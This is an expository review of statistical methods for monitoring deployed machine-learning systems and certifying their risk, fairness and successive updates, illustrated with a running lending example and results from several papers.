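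Each decision changes the population, so old observations go out of date. The monitor handles this with a *change function*, which gives each event's effect on a group's average. If a default lowers one borrower's score by 1 point and the group has N members, the group's average falls by 1/N. The monitor can therefore adjust an earlier observation for all the known changes since then and use it to estimate today's average. A series of observed scores gives an unbiased estimate of the gap, with an error bound for finite samples.

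An outside watchdog could run the monitor because it works without information about how the bank makes decisions or how likely people are to repay. But the change function must be correct. If a recession lowers everyone's score, or people with low scores stop applying, the group's average changes without any loan event to account for it. Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated lending, where the simulator's rules determine how scores change. A real lender would have to work out the change function from the credit bureau's scoring rules.

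### When labels arrive late

All these monitors, except those that check only approval rates, need to know how each decision turned out. Card fraud can take weeks to be discovered, and a loan can take years to default. If the lender makes 100 decisions a day and each outcome takes 60 days to arrive, it makes 6,000 decisions after a harmful change before it learns the outcome of the first.

Late labels can also cause false alarms if good and bad outcomes arrive at different speeds. A default may be visible after three months, but full repayment only at the end of the loan. A lender that updates the evidence as each outcome arrives would see mostly defaults at first. It can avoid this by judging every loan at the same age, for example by checking whether the borrower defaulted within twelve months, but then every alarm comes at least a year late.

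While waiting for labels, many companies monitor proxies such as the mix of applicants, the spread of scores or the model's confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested a combination of such proxies on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The proxies detected every change that affected the inputs but missed every change in the link between inputs and fraud that left the inputs looking the same.

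No method could have done better with inputs alone. If the same kinds of applicants keep arriving but more of them default, the applications will look the same as before. Fraudsters have a reason to create this situation by making their transactions look ordinary. Estimating performance from the model's own confidence doesn't help either, because it assumes the confidence is still accurate. Solozobov notes that these estimates are typically too high when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed.

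### Monitoring without labels

Schirmer and colleagues nevertheless provide a monitor that needs no labels and has a guarantee, which depends on an added assumption. They designed it for *test-time adaptation*, in which a model updates itself on new, unlabelled cases. These updates can help the model cope with a shift, but can also make it collapse without any visible sign.

Their monitor flags cases on which the model is uncertain. For yes-or-no errors, its estimate amounts to

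error rate ≥ share of cases flagged now − share of calibration cases flagged although the model was right

Suppose 4% of all calibration cases were false flags of this kind, and the monitor now flags 25% of cases. The error rate is then at least 21%, provided that the percentage of cases that are false flags has risen by no more than the percentage that are missed errors. If the model has merely become less confident, so that 20% of cases are false flags and 1% are missed errors, the true error rate is 6% and the bound is wrong.

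In tests on images with several adaptation methods, the monitor raised no alarm when nothing changed and raised one within 25 steps of a severe shift. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label. The assumption usually held after a short warm-up, but Schirmer and colleagues could check this only because they had the labels. For adaptation methods that change only a model's last layer, uncertainty was too weak a signal, so they had to use a different measure.

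### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A small random sample of labels removes the need for that assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label most cases and human labels to correct its errors. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average loss by the model's labels on unlabelled cases + (average loss by true labels − average loss by the model's labels) on labelled cases

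Suppose an AI judge finds violations in 4% of the unlabelled files. On the labelled files, it finds violations in 3% and humans find them in 6%, so the corrected estimate is 4% + (6% − 3%) = 7%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but a better judge makes it less variable. The method can also use past data to decide how much weight to give the judge. It then applies the harmful-shift test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to the corrected estimates.

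Zhang and colleagues tested this with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and with a failure probability of 25%, which is high.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with labels and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification with growing noise | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |

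With the predictions, the alarm came 30 to 40 steps earlier, but most of the delay remained, partly because the test uses the average since deployment. The quality of the judge made a similar difference. On the language task, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with a small Qwen model.

The label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the image test. The model it monitored was fixed, and they say that their way of setting the uncertainty cutoff works less well for fixed models.

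The labelled cases must be a representative sample of all cases, or the correction will be wrong. A lender can arrange this for wrongful refusals by having staff review files at random. It can't do so for repayment, because it sees repayment only for the applicants it approved.

### Telling a higher overall rate from a worse model

After an alarm, the lender has to decide what to fix. If twice as many borrowers default in a recession, the model's scores may still separate safer borrowers from riskier ones as well as before, in which case adjusting the overall level of the scores would be enough. If the scores no longer predict who defaults, the lender needs a new model.

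Xu's method separates these two cases. Xu applied it to mortgage *prepayment*, when borrowers pay off a loan early, often because interest rates have fallen. In the underlying model,

log-odds of prepayment = level + slope × log-odds predicted by the model

A change in the level makes prepayment more or less common overall. A lower slope means that a difference in scores corresponds to a smaller difference in real behaviour. (A lower slope alone doesn't change the order in which the model ranks borrowers.)

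The method takes the number of prepayments in a month as given and uses only which loans prepaid. Suppose a model gives two loans prepayment chances of 20% and 5%, and exactly one of them prepays. If the slope is 1 and the level is 0, the odds are 0.25 and 0.053, so the chance that it was the first loan is 0.25/0.303, or 83%. If a fall in interest rates triples both odds, this chance is still 83%. With a slope of 0.5, it would be 69%. Which loans prepay therefore provides information about the slope that doesn't depend on the level.

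Each month, Xu multiplies the evidence by how many times more likely the month's prepayments are under a low slope than under the lowest acceptable slope. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The proof assumes that the log-odds formula is right and that loans are independent once the month's level is fixed.

Xu tested the method on public records of 1.3 million American mortgages, retraining one model every January and leaving another unchanged from 2015. During the test period, from January 2016 to August 2025, a separate monitor for the overall level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. The slope monitor raised no alarm for either. A team following these results would have adjusted the overall level and had no alarm indicating that either model needed rebuilding.

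Banks often measure accuracy by how frequently a model gives a higher score to a loan that prepays than to one that doesn't, but this measure would have been harder to interpret. For the retrained model, Xu estimates that 70% of the measure's month-to-month variance would have occurred even with a constant slope (95% interval 48% to 100%).

Xu also ran a more sensitive detector for any change in the slope. It starts a new confidence sequence every month and signals when no single slope is consistent with all of them. It found a downward change for the fixed model in April 2018 and an upward one for the retrained model in August 2019. Its guarantee is weaker because restarting removes the limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm. With δ = 5%, the guarantee is only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

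A monitor that avoids mistaking a change in level for a change in slope also takes longer to detect a change in slope. In simulations with 4,000 loans, the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, and a version of the slope monitor that was restarted monthly took a median of 45 months to detect the drop. A simpler chart of the scores took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of simulations in which the level had shifted substantially and the slope had not changed.

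## Can a system correct its own violations while it runs?

After a monitor raises an alarm, someone still has to fix the system. A system can instead correct itself by becoming more cautious after each violation and slightly less cautious after each acceptable decision. This keeps the long-run violation rate near the tolerance however the population changes, but it allows long runs of violations. Stronger guarantees, such as a limit on the risk at every step or a fairness limit that holds exactly after 100 decisions, require either more knowledge of the system or the power to override individual decisions.

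### Correction by feedback

In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced *adaptive conformal inference* for models that return a set of plausible answers. The method adjusts a, the error level at which the model builds its next set:

new a = old a + η(α − error)

The error is 1 if the last set omitted the true answer and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. Lowering a makes the sets larger. *Rolling risk control*, by Shai Feldman and colleagues, extends the idea to graded losses and to other settings that control how cautious a system is.

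For the lender, the setting is λ, the score at or above which the system automatically refuses an applicant. After a decision with loss z, the rule is

new λ = old λ + η(z − α)

With η = 0.02 and α = 5%, each wrongful refusal raises λ by 0.019 and every other decision lowers it by 0.001, so it takes 19 other decisions to reverse the increase from one wrongful refusal.

Adding up the updates over T decisions shows why the average loss approaches α. All the intermediate values of λ cancel, which leaves

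average loss = α + (last λ − first λ) / (ηT)

The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows, as long as λ stays within a fixed range. Scores never exceed 1, so when λ is above 1 there are no automatic refusals and therefore no violations, and λ falls. It never rises above 1.019. If λ starts at 0.9, the number of violations never exceeds 5% of decisions by more than six. The violation rate is therefore at most 5.6% after 1,000 decisions and 5.06% after 10,000.

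The lender's rate could stay below 5% if its model rarely makes mistakes. In adaptive conformal inference, the average error rate approaches α whether it starts above or below it, because the least cautious setting returns an empty set, which always omits the true answer.

This argument involves no probability, so there is no δ and no assumption about the data. The guarantee holds even if applicants react to the system and the lender retrains the model every night. But the lender has to learn the loss of each decision soon after making it, so the method suits wrongful refusals better than loan defaults.

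### What the average hides

Suppose the lender makes 500 decisions a week and uses a smaller step, η = 0.002. For ten weeks the model makes no mistakes, and λ falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Then a software fault gives a score of 0.94 to a series of applicants who meet the criteria. Each wrongful refusal raises λ by only 0.0019, so the lender refuses 285 of them before λ passes 0.94. All the violations happen in one week, but the overall rate is 285 in 5,285, or 5.4%, which is within the bound.

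With η = 0.02, λ would rise from 0.4 to 0.94 after 29 wrongful refusals. But larger steps make the threshold jump after every isolated mistake, so applicants with the same score would more often get different decisions on different days.

The violations can also all fall on one group. If group B makes up 20% of applicants, a violation rate of 25% in B and zero in A still averages 5%. The lender can prevent this by running a separate λ for each group, but the six extra violations are then averaged over fewer applicants, so after 100 applicants from B, the bound for that group is still 11%.

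A lender could deliberately stay within the tolerance by sending 19 of every 20 applicants to its staff and wrongly refusing the other.

### Feedback in a language-model recommender

The lender always has a setting that can't cause a violation, but some systems don't. *FAIDER* (Wu and He, 2026) applied feedback to language models that recommend films. Such a model may suggest different films to a man and a woman with the same viewing history.

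Their method builds each list one film at a time. It measures disparity as the largest difference in meaning between the list so far and the reference recommendations for similar users of the other gender, using numerical representations of the text. It then picks the film with the highest value of

log-probability under the model − λ × disparity

A finished list counts as a violation if its disparity exceeds a fixed cutoff. After each list, λ changes by η(violation − α), where violation is 1 if the list was a violation and 0 otherwise, and λ never falls below zero. With the paper's values of η = 0.05 and α = 5%, a violation raises λ by 0.0475 and an acceptable list lowers it by 0.0025.

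The sum of the updates again limits the violation rate, but only if λ can't grow without limit. Wu and He therefore assume that at some level λ*, the penalty is always strong enough to prevent a violation. If λ* is 4 and λ starts at zero, the violation rate after T lists is at most 5% + 81/T, which is 13.1% for 1,000 lists and 5.8% for 10,000. The assumption fails if none of the available films would give an acceptable list. It can also fail if an acceptable list exists but choosing one film at a time doesn't find it. Violations can then continue however large λ becomes. A stricter variant returns no list in such cases.

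Wu and He tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens and Amazon, with gender as the protected attribute. They measured how much a user's recommendations changed when only the stated gender changed, and what share of the films the user later chose appeared in the top ten recommendations.

| Data and model | Shift, no control | Shift, feedback | Share found, no control | Share found, feedback |
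|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, Qwen3-8B | 0.742 | 0.474 | 40.2% | 39.0% |
| MovieLens, Llama3.1-8B | 0.701 | 0.243 | 35.8% | 35.2% |
| Amazon, Qwen3-8B | 0.814 | 0.491 | 31.7% | 31.8% |
| Amazon, Llama3.1-8B | 0.768 | 0.411 | 29.6% | 29.7% |

The recommendations became much less sensitive to gender with little loss in quality. However, the recommended films came from a supplied list instead of being proposed by the model. Wu and He also don't report how often lists exceeded the cutoff, so the results don't test the bound.

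### A limit on risk at every step

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) limits a robot's risk at every step, because a good long-run average can still include a crash. The robot has a safety score, based on its braking distance and its distance from obstacles, which must not fall below zero. Before each move, a filter predicts the next score and subtracts a safety margin to allow for prediction errors. It then changes the planned move as little as possible to keep the result high enough. A large margin is safe but makes the robot slower.

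The robot starts with a margin that its designers know is always sufficient, and switches to smaller ones as evidence builds up:

1. At every step, record which candidate margins the prediction error exceeded.
2. For each candidate, accumulate evidence that the chance of this is below a test level, such as 25%. The test is the same kind of bet that can certify a lender's violation rate.
3. Certify the candidate when the evidence reaches 1/δ.
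4. Use the smallest certified margin whose risk can't have risen by more than a set allowance, such as 5 percentage points, since its test. If there is none, use the original large margin.

The last step is necessary because a certificate shows only that the risk was low at some point during the test. It requires a known limit on how fast the risk can rise, much as performative risk control requires a limit on how strongly applicants react. If the limit on how fast the risk can rise is correct, with probability at least 1 − δ the risk is at most α = 30% at every step.

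Trakas and colleagues simulated 200 runs of a robot through a maze. With adaptive conformal inference, the robot broke the safety condition in 15.8% of steps on average, but the risk exceeded 30% at least once in 99.5% of runs, counting borderline cases. With the certified margins, the risk never exceeded 30%. At one setting, the best version used an average margin about half the original and reduced the average time to finish from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds.

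A limit on each step also gives a limit for a whole run. If the robot starts in a safe position, the chance that it becomes unsafe within T steps is at most

δ + 1 − (1 − α)^(T − n)

where n is the number of steps before any certificate is possible. At α = 30% and δ = 20%, this bound reaches 100% only five steps after n, so it says nothing useful about the maze. To keep the total below 10% for 1,000 steps, with δ = 5%, α would have to be about 0.005%. Certifying a smaller margin at that level would take at least 58,000 steps without a single excessive error.

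### Fairness shields

To prevent accidents, engineers use *shields*, small programs that check another system's actions and override some of them. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) used them to stop simulated cars from hitting other road users. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) applied them to fairness, with a shield that guarantees that after a fixed number of decisions, such as 100, the gap between two groups' approval rates is at most α. This guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic because it covers only the people who applied, not a wider population.

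For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of overriding it. It then chooses the decision with the lowest expected total cost, out of those that still allow the limit to be met. Cano and colleagues compute these choices backwards. At the end, the remaining cost is zero if the gap is within α and infinite if it isn't. Before that, the expected remaining cost is the average, over all possible next applicants, of

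min(cost after following the model, override cost + cost after overriding it)

For approval rates, the calculation needs only the number of applicants and the number of approvals in each of the two groups. It took about a second for 100 decisions. It also needs an estimate of upcoming recommendations, but a wrong estimate only makes the overrides more disruptive than necessary.

Suppose α is 10 points, and after 99 decisions the lender has approved 30 of 50 applicants from A and 24 of 49 from B. If the last applicant is from B, the shield has to approve them whatever their file contains, because a refusal would leave approval rates of 60% and 48%. If the last applicant is from A, the shield has to refuse them, again regardless of their file, because an approval would leave rates of 60.8% and 49%.

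Cano and colleagues tested shields on census, bank marketing, German credit and COMPAS data. Without a shield, the models exceeded the limit on approval rates in 44% of cases and the limit for equal opportunity in 65%, but with a shield they never exceeded either. The table shows how much accuracy ordinary models lost with the shield at a limit of 10 points. The figures appear to be shares of the original accuracy. The last column is calculated from the accuracies and base rates in the paper.

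| Data and groups | Loss, approval rates | Loss, equal opportunity | Loss from refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 1.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Bank marketing, age | 8.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| COMPAS, race | 1.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| German credit, gender | 0.5% | 54.4% | 60.3% |

The loss in utility is usually small when the shield limits the gap in approval rates, but for equal opportunity it is almost as large as the loss from refusing everyone, which would also close the gap. A likely reason is that the shield receives information about who was qualified only after each decision, so it has to allow for the worst case to guarantee that it meets the limit.

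A lender that runs for years needs the limit to hold at the end of every period, and repeating the same shield doesn't ensure this. Suppose 1 person from A and 99 from B apply in one period, and the lender refuses them all. In the next period, 99 from A and 1 from B apply, and it approves them all. The gap in approval rates is zero in each period but 98 points over both. A *dynamic* shield avoids this by recomputing its plan from the full record at the start of each period, provided that enough people from each group appear. In tests with ten periods of 50 decisions, it kept the gap within the limit in every run, while a repeated shield did so in 96% of runs. At a limit of 10 points, the dynamic shield lost 0.5% to 2.1% of accuracy, and the repeated shield lost 2.0% to 8.5%.

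### Energy shields

A fairness shield can leave the model's decisions unchanged for most of a period and then take complete control near the end. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) replaces this with random overrides that become more likely as the imbalance grows. An *energy function*, which is zero at a chosen balance point and rises on both sides, sets the probability of an override. The shield overrides only decisions that would push the imbalance further from that point.

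Suppose the lender's model approves 60% of A and 40% of B, the balance point is a gap of zero, and the override probability is 50 × gap², capped at 1. At a gap of 10 points, the shield reverses half of the approvals in A and half of the refusals in B. At 5 points, it reverses 12.5% of each, which brings the approval rates to 52.5% and 47.5%. These rates are 5 points apart, so the gap settles there. In the long run, the shield overrides 7.5% of all decisions.

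Cano and colleagues prove that the gap converges to this value with probability 1. To choose the right function, the designer has to know how far apart the groups' approval rates would be without the shield. For a simpler case with one running average, they prove that the shield can estimate the model's natural rate while running. If that rate keeps changing, a strong enough shield can still keep the average within a range in the long run, but it can't make the average converge.

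The short-term guarantee limits the chance that the gap is outside a tolerated range after t decisions. Leaving out a small term for the chance that one group has hardly appeared, the limit is

exp(−Kt × (distance to the lower end)²) + exp(−Kt × (distance to the upper end)²)

The distances are measured from the long-run gap to the ends of the range, and K is the smaller group's share of applicants divided by 32. If the groups are equal in size and the lender tolerates gaps of up to 25 points either way, the limit falls below 5% only after about 4,800 decisions. The theorem requires the range to include the gap that the model would have without a shield, here 20 points, so it can't show how soon the shield would bring an unacceptable gap into the range. Cano and colleagues instead calculate the probabilities exactly for early decisions.

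They compared the shields over 500 decisions on the census, COMPAS and German credit data. All the shields had a limit of 15 points, and the energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5 points. The table gives averages over 18 combinations of data, groups and training method.

| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Final gap | Decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.3 points | 2.6 points | 4.9% |
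| Fairness, repeated | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 4.7% |
| Fairness, dynamic | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 1.2% |

The dynamic shield intervened least because it was designed only to keep the gap within 15 points. The experiment didn't measure lost accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the energy shield's smaller gap reduced accuracy.

### Similar people, different decisions

When a shield overrides individual decisions to repair a running total, two people with identical files can get different answers because one applied later. In the lender's example, the last applicant from B gets a loan whatever their file contains. Shields can also override decisions when a gap is due to chance rather than bias. If an even-handed model approves half of each group on average, and 50 people from each group apply, the gap will exceed 10 points by chance in about 27% of runs. A fairness shield would have to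 override decisions in all of those runs.

To reduce the unfairness to individuals, Cano and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper penalizing the shield less for reversing decisions about which the model is unsure than for reversing others. The people affected would then mostly be borderline applicants, whom the model could barely tell apart anyway. Some unfairness would remain, because a shield close to its deadline may have no borderline applicants left. The idea is untested, since the experiments gave every override the same penalty.

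Random overrides spread the burden more evenly. Under an energy shield, two people from the same group who apply at about the same time and get the same recommendation have nearly the same odds of being overridden. But a refused applicant may not accept a random draw as a fair reason, and the odds still depend on earlier applicants.

The lender could also move a threshold, as the feedback rule does, instead of reversing individual decisions. People in the same group with the same score are then treated alike on a given day, although the threshold may be different a month later. The guarantee is weaker, because moving a threshold can't ensure that the totals are right by a deadline.

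A lender can also reduce the number of overrides by improving the model. In the 2024 experiments, shields typically reduced accuracy less when the model had already been trained with a fairness method. If a shield often overrides the model, the lender has good reason to replace the model and can keep the shield to handle the gaps that remain.

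## How can many successive updates be approved without letting quality slip?

A lender that keeps replacing its model has to approve each new version, and quality can fall even if each check is sound on its own. Each check is another chance to approve a bad version by mistake. A reused test set gradually stops being independent of the models it tests. And if each version is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before, the losses can add up.

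### False approvals accumulate

Testing 20 unacceptable updates at δ = 5% can give a 64% chance of approving at least one of them, as with the 20 variants for reading payslips. The chance is the same whether the updates arrive in one afternoon or over five years.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a search through 100 candidate updates. A candidate was allowed to score up to 2 percentage points below the incumbent, the version already in use. All 100 were actually 2.05 points below it, so releasing any of them counted as harmful. The tests used 2,048 cases, and each allowed a 5% chance (δ) of wrongly passing a candidate. Releasing any candidate that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing δ by 100, the number of candidates, reduced this to 3.0%.

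The simulation is close to a worst case because the candidates were only just beyond the limit, where false approvals are most likely, and their errors were independent. Successive versions of a real model tend to pass or fail together, so false approvals accumulate more slowly. A developer can also avoid the correction by picking one candidate on separate data and testing only that one, as a Seldonian algorithm does.

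### A test set wears out

Dividing δ by the number of candidates is enough if the developer chose them all before seeing any results. Usually, though, the developer uses one version's results to change the next, so information about the test cases gets into the models.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed this with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label. An analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new cases. The analyst had used the test set only to check variables, but 10,000 checks were enough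 to fit the classifier to that set.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the developer learns from each question:

1. Compute the requested figure, such as a model's accuracy, on both the training set and the test set.
2. If the two figures are close, report the training figure. The developer learns only that they agree.
3. Otherwise, report the test figure with random noise added, and deduct one from an "overfitting budget".
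4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the comparison in step 2. The noise limits how much any single test case can affect the answers, so the developer can't tailor a model to individual cases. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, but the experiment used less noise than the proof requires.

The proof requires a very large test set. Its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but the constants are large. For 100 questions, answers accurate to within 5 percentage points, δ = 5% and an overfitting budget of 1, the formula gives about 5.5 million test cases.

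### Telling the developer only yes or no

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, looked for methods that work with the few hundred cases a hospital might have. Under their procedures, the developer learns only whether each update passed.

This makes it possible to count every candidate the developer could propose. After one test, the developer has seen either a pass or a fail, and might propose a different second candidate in each case. Over 20 tests, this gives a tree of 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million, possible candidates. Dividing δ among all of them protects even against a developer who is trying to exploit the test set. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 5%, the lender would need 5.6 times as many cases as for a single test with the same margin. If the lender replaces the test set after two approvals, the tree has only 210 possible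 candidates, and the lender needs 2.8 times as many cases as for a single test.

Dividing δ equally wastes most of it on candidates that the developer will never propose. Feng and colleagues improve on this in two ways. When an update passes, they transfer its share of δ to later tests, a method they call alpha-recycling. They also account for similarity between models, since similar ones tend to make the same errors on the test set. In the most effective version of their method, the developer commits in advance to a plan for generating updates, and tests become easier to pass the more closely the actual updates follow the plan.

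In one simulation, the original model was already the best possible, and a developer tried 50 changes designed to exploit a test set of 100 cases. Testing each change at an uncorrected 10% significance level approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the area under the ROC curve, a standard accuracy measure, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected procedures kept the chance of any false approval within 10%.

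A second simulation used 800 test cases and a developer whose updates were mostly good. Out of 15 possible tests, equal division approved an average of two updates, recycling alone 4.5, and the method with a plan 5.5.

All these methods assume that the test cases still represent the people the system serves. A lender that reuses the same files for five years may avoid overfitting to them, but it will still be testing its models on applicants from five years ago.

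### How small losses add up

Quality can decline even if every check gives the right answer. Drug regulators call this problem *bio-creep*, and know it from trials that test only whether a new drug is "not much worse" than the current one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, effectiveness can fall a little each time.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in diagnostic software. It measures sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than a non-inferiority margin, ε, and at least one improves.

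Suppose ε is 0.05, and each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, alternating which one falls. Every update is acceptable compared with the one before. But each pair of updates lowers both measures by 0.0125, so 40 updates lower both by 0.25. Software that began with 79% sensitivity and specificity would end with 54% for both, not much better than flipping a coin.

Feng and colleagues simulated six approval policies. BAC and BABR, named after the error rates they limit, compare each candidate with every version approved so far. The table shows specificity; sensitivity followed the same pattern.

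| Policy | What an update must beat or match | Proposals get steadily worse (final) | Proposals improve, then rise and fall (final) | Proposals use ever more data (average over run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | useless model | 71.2% | 92.8% |
| Reset | The current version | 71.9% | 80.1% | 87.9% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.8% | 74.9% | 88.4% |
| BAC | All approved versions | 78.1% | 79.9% | 85.8% |
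| BABR | All approved versions | 78.2% | 79.9% | 85.8% |
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

When proposals got steadily worse, Reset approved about nine updates, and performance fell by 7 points on both measures. Baseline prevented this decline, but it failed when proposals first improved and then fluctuated, because it could approve a model that was much worse than the current version but still better than the original. BAC and BABR did well in both cases. They were slower to approve good updates in the last simulation, although their final models were within half a point of the best.

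Comparing each update with all approved versions works because it catches small losses that add up over several updates. In the example with 40 updates, the second update is 0.0125 below the original on both measures, so it improves on neither and fails. If every approval is correct, no measure can be more than ε below its best level in any approved version.

The policy uses fixed sequence testing, so each comparison can use the full δ. It tests the candidate against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. However, each extra comparison gives a good candidate another chance to fail by bad luck.

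### Earning back the error budget

The BAC policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds, here to 0.2. Each test uses part of this allowance, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Without a window, it would never become available again, and later tests would have so little left that almost no update could pass. But the limit applies to each window separately, so the expected total over ten windows in a row could reach two bad approvals.

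BABR uses *alpha-investing*, a method in which successful tests earn a larger allowance for later ones. (Statisticians often write the allowed error rate as alpha, which is δ here.) An approved version becomes a new benchmark if a separate test shows that it is better than the last benchmark. The policy then keeps

total spent in the window / (1 + new benchmarks in the window) ≤ 0.2

With three new benchmarks, BABR's error allowance is 0.8 instead of 0.2. A developer that makes real progress therefore gets faster approvals, but the policy also tolerates more mistakes. If the allowance grew with each approval instead of each new benchmark, a developer could easily inflate it by alternating between two almost equally good models.

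### Error budgets that never run out

An owner who wants to limit the chance of ever approving a bad update to at most δ can divide δ among the updates in ever smaller shares, as a simple confidence sequence divides it among looks at the data. If the shares are proportional to 1/k², update k gets 6δ/(π²k²). The table uses δ = 5% and shows how many consecutive cases must be free of violations to certify that the risk is at most 5%.

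| Update | Share of δ | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 69 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 158 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 248 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000030% | 338 |

A single test at the full 5% needs 59 clean cases. The shares shrink quickly, but the number of clean cases needed grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the share, so a tenfold increase in the update number adds about 90 cases. A lender that knows it will make exactly 100 updates could divide δ equally among them and use 149 clean cases for each. This requires more cases than the shrinking shares do for the first seven updates and fewer for the rest.

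Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proves that such a schedule works even when the choice of each update depends on all earlier results, provided each check uses new data. It rules out bio-creep, as he claims, only in the sense that no certificate is likely to be false. If each update may be up to 1 point worse than the last, 40 correct certificates could still allow a total loss of almost 40 points.

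Zhang and colleagues point out that tolerances accumulate, as error probabilities do, and they mention a budget for the total loss as one solution. Shrinking ε takes far more data than shrinking δ, because the data needed grows with 1/ε². Suppose the lender allows a total loss of 5 points and divides it among the updates in proportion to 1/k². With Hoeffding's inequality and the shares of δ in the table, a candidate that scored the same as the incumbent would need about 7,600 cases to pass as the first update and 175 million as the tenth. Comparing every update with a fixed reference takes much less data.

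### Checking every slice of users

An update can improve average performance and still harm one language, region or group of customers. Zhang and colleagues call these groups slices and require that a candidate be no more than ε worse than the incumbent on any of them. They test both versions on the same cases. If the candidate fails on even one slice, they keep the incumbent, which always meets the requirement.

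Many release checks look for significant evidence of harm and approve the update if they find none. This makes harmful updates easier to approve when the data are poor, just as the fairness audit certifies the smallest groups most easily. Suppose a candidate is 20 points worse, the largest acceptable loss ε is 5 points, and the estimate has a standard error of 10 points. The candidate passes a check for significant harm 56% of the time. It passes a *non-inferiority* test, which requires evidence that the loss is at most ε, less than 0.1% of the time.

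The usual check misses more harmful updates as slices are added, because it divides δ among its tests for harm, making each less sensitive. In a simulation with 32 slices of 512 cases each, an update made performance on one slice 2.2 points worse, just beyond the tolerance of 2 points. The usual check released the update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority test. The non-inferiority test doesn't need to divide δ among the slices, because a harmful update can be released only if it passes on the slice it harms, and the probability of that is at most δ.

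Good updates are harder to approve, since they must pass on every slice. When every slice had improved by 1 point, the test approved the update in only 24% of trials with 512 cases per slice, but in essentially all trials with 2,048.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a small public set of handwritten digits, treating each digit as a slice. With about 36 test cases per digit and ε = 3 points, Hoeffding's inequality required an observed improvement of 38 points, which was impossible because the incumbent was already right more than 90% of the time. All ten runs kept the incumbent. In five of them, further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, and the proposed candidates, which blended the old and new models, were nearly as good as the new ones. Even a candidate equal to the incumbent would have needed about 6,658 test cases per digit to be approved.

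The method works with any score that has a known range and applies to individual cases. It doesn't work with unbounded scores or with measures that apply only to a whole collection of outputs, such as some translation scores. It also can't protect a group that nobody has defined as a slice.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Hoeffding's inequality ignores a fact that makes many updates easier to check, which is that the old and new versions usually make the same decision. Where they agree, they have the same loss, so the case can't affect the difference between them. Balachandran bases a method called DISCERN on this. For losses between 0 and 1,

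increase in risk ≤ share of cases on which the versions disagree

The lender can measure how often the two versions disagree, without labels, by running both on incoming applications. If an upper bound on the disagreement rate is below ε, the lender can approve the update without reviewing any files.

Otherwise, the lender reviews a random sample of the applications on which the two versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 400 of 10,000 applications and staff review half of those. Staff find 30 wrongful refusals by the candidate and 50 by the incumbent. Each reviewed case counts twice, so the estimated change in risk is 2 × (30 − 50) / 10,000, or −0.4 percentage points. A confidence sequence around this estimate lets the lender stop reviewing as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

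If ρ is the disagreement rate, the number of labels needed grows roughly as ρ²/ε² when only disagreements are labelled, compared with ρ/ε² when cases are labelled without checking for disagreement. Balachandran proves that no method can improve on ρ²/ε², apart from constants and logarithmic factors. When the versions disagree on 4% of cases, labelling only disagreements reduces the number of labels by a factor of roughly 25.

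DISCERN was tested on 785 pairs of models with ε = 1 point. Of the checks on acceptable updates, 56% needed no labels. Among those where the models disagreed too much to certify the update without labels, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the same statistical method labelled every case. In the main experiment, DISCERN detected 98.6% of updates that were at least 2 points worse and raised no false alarms.

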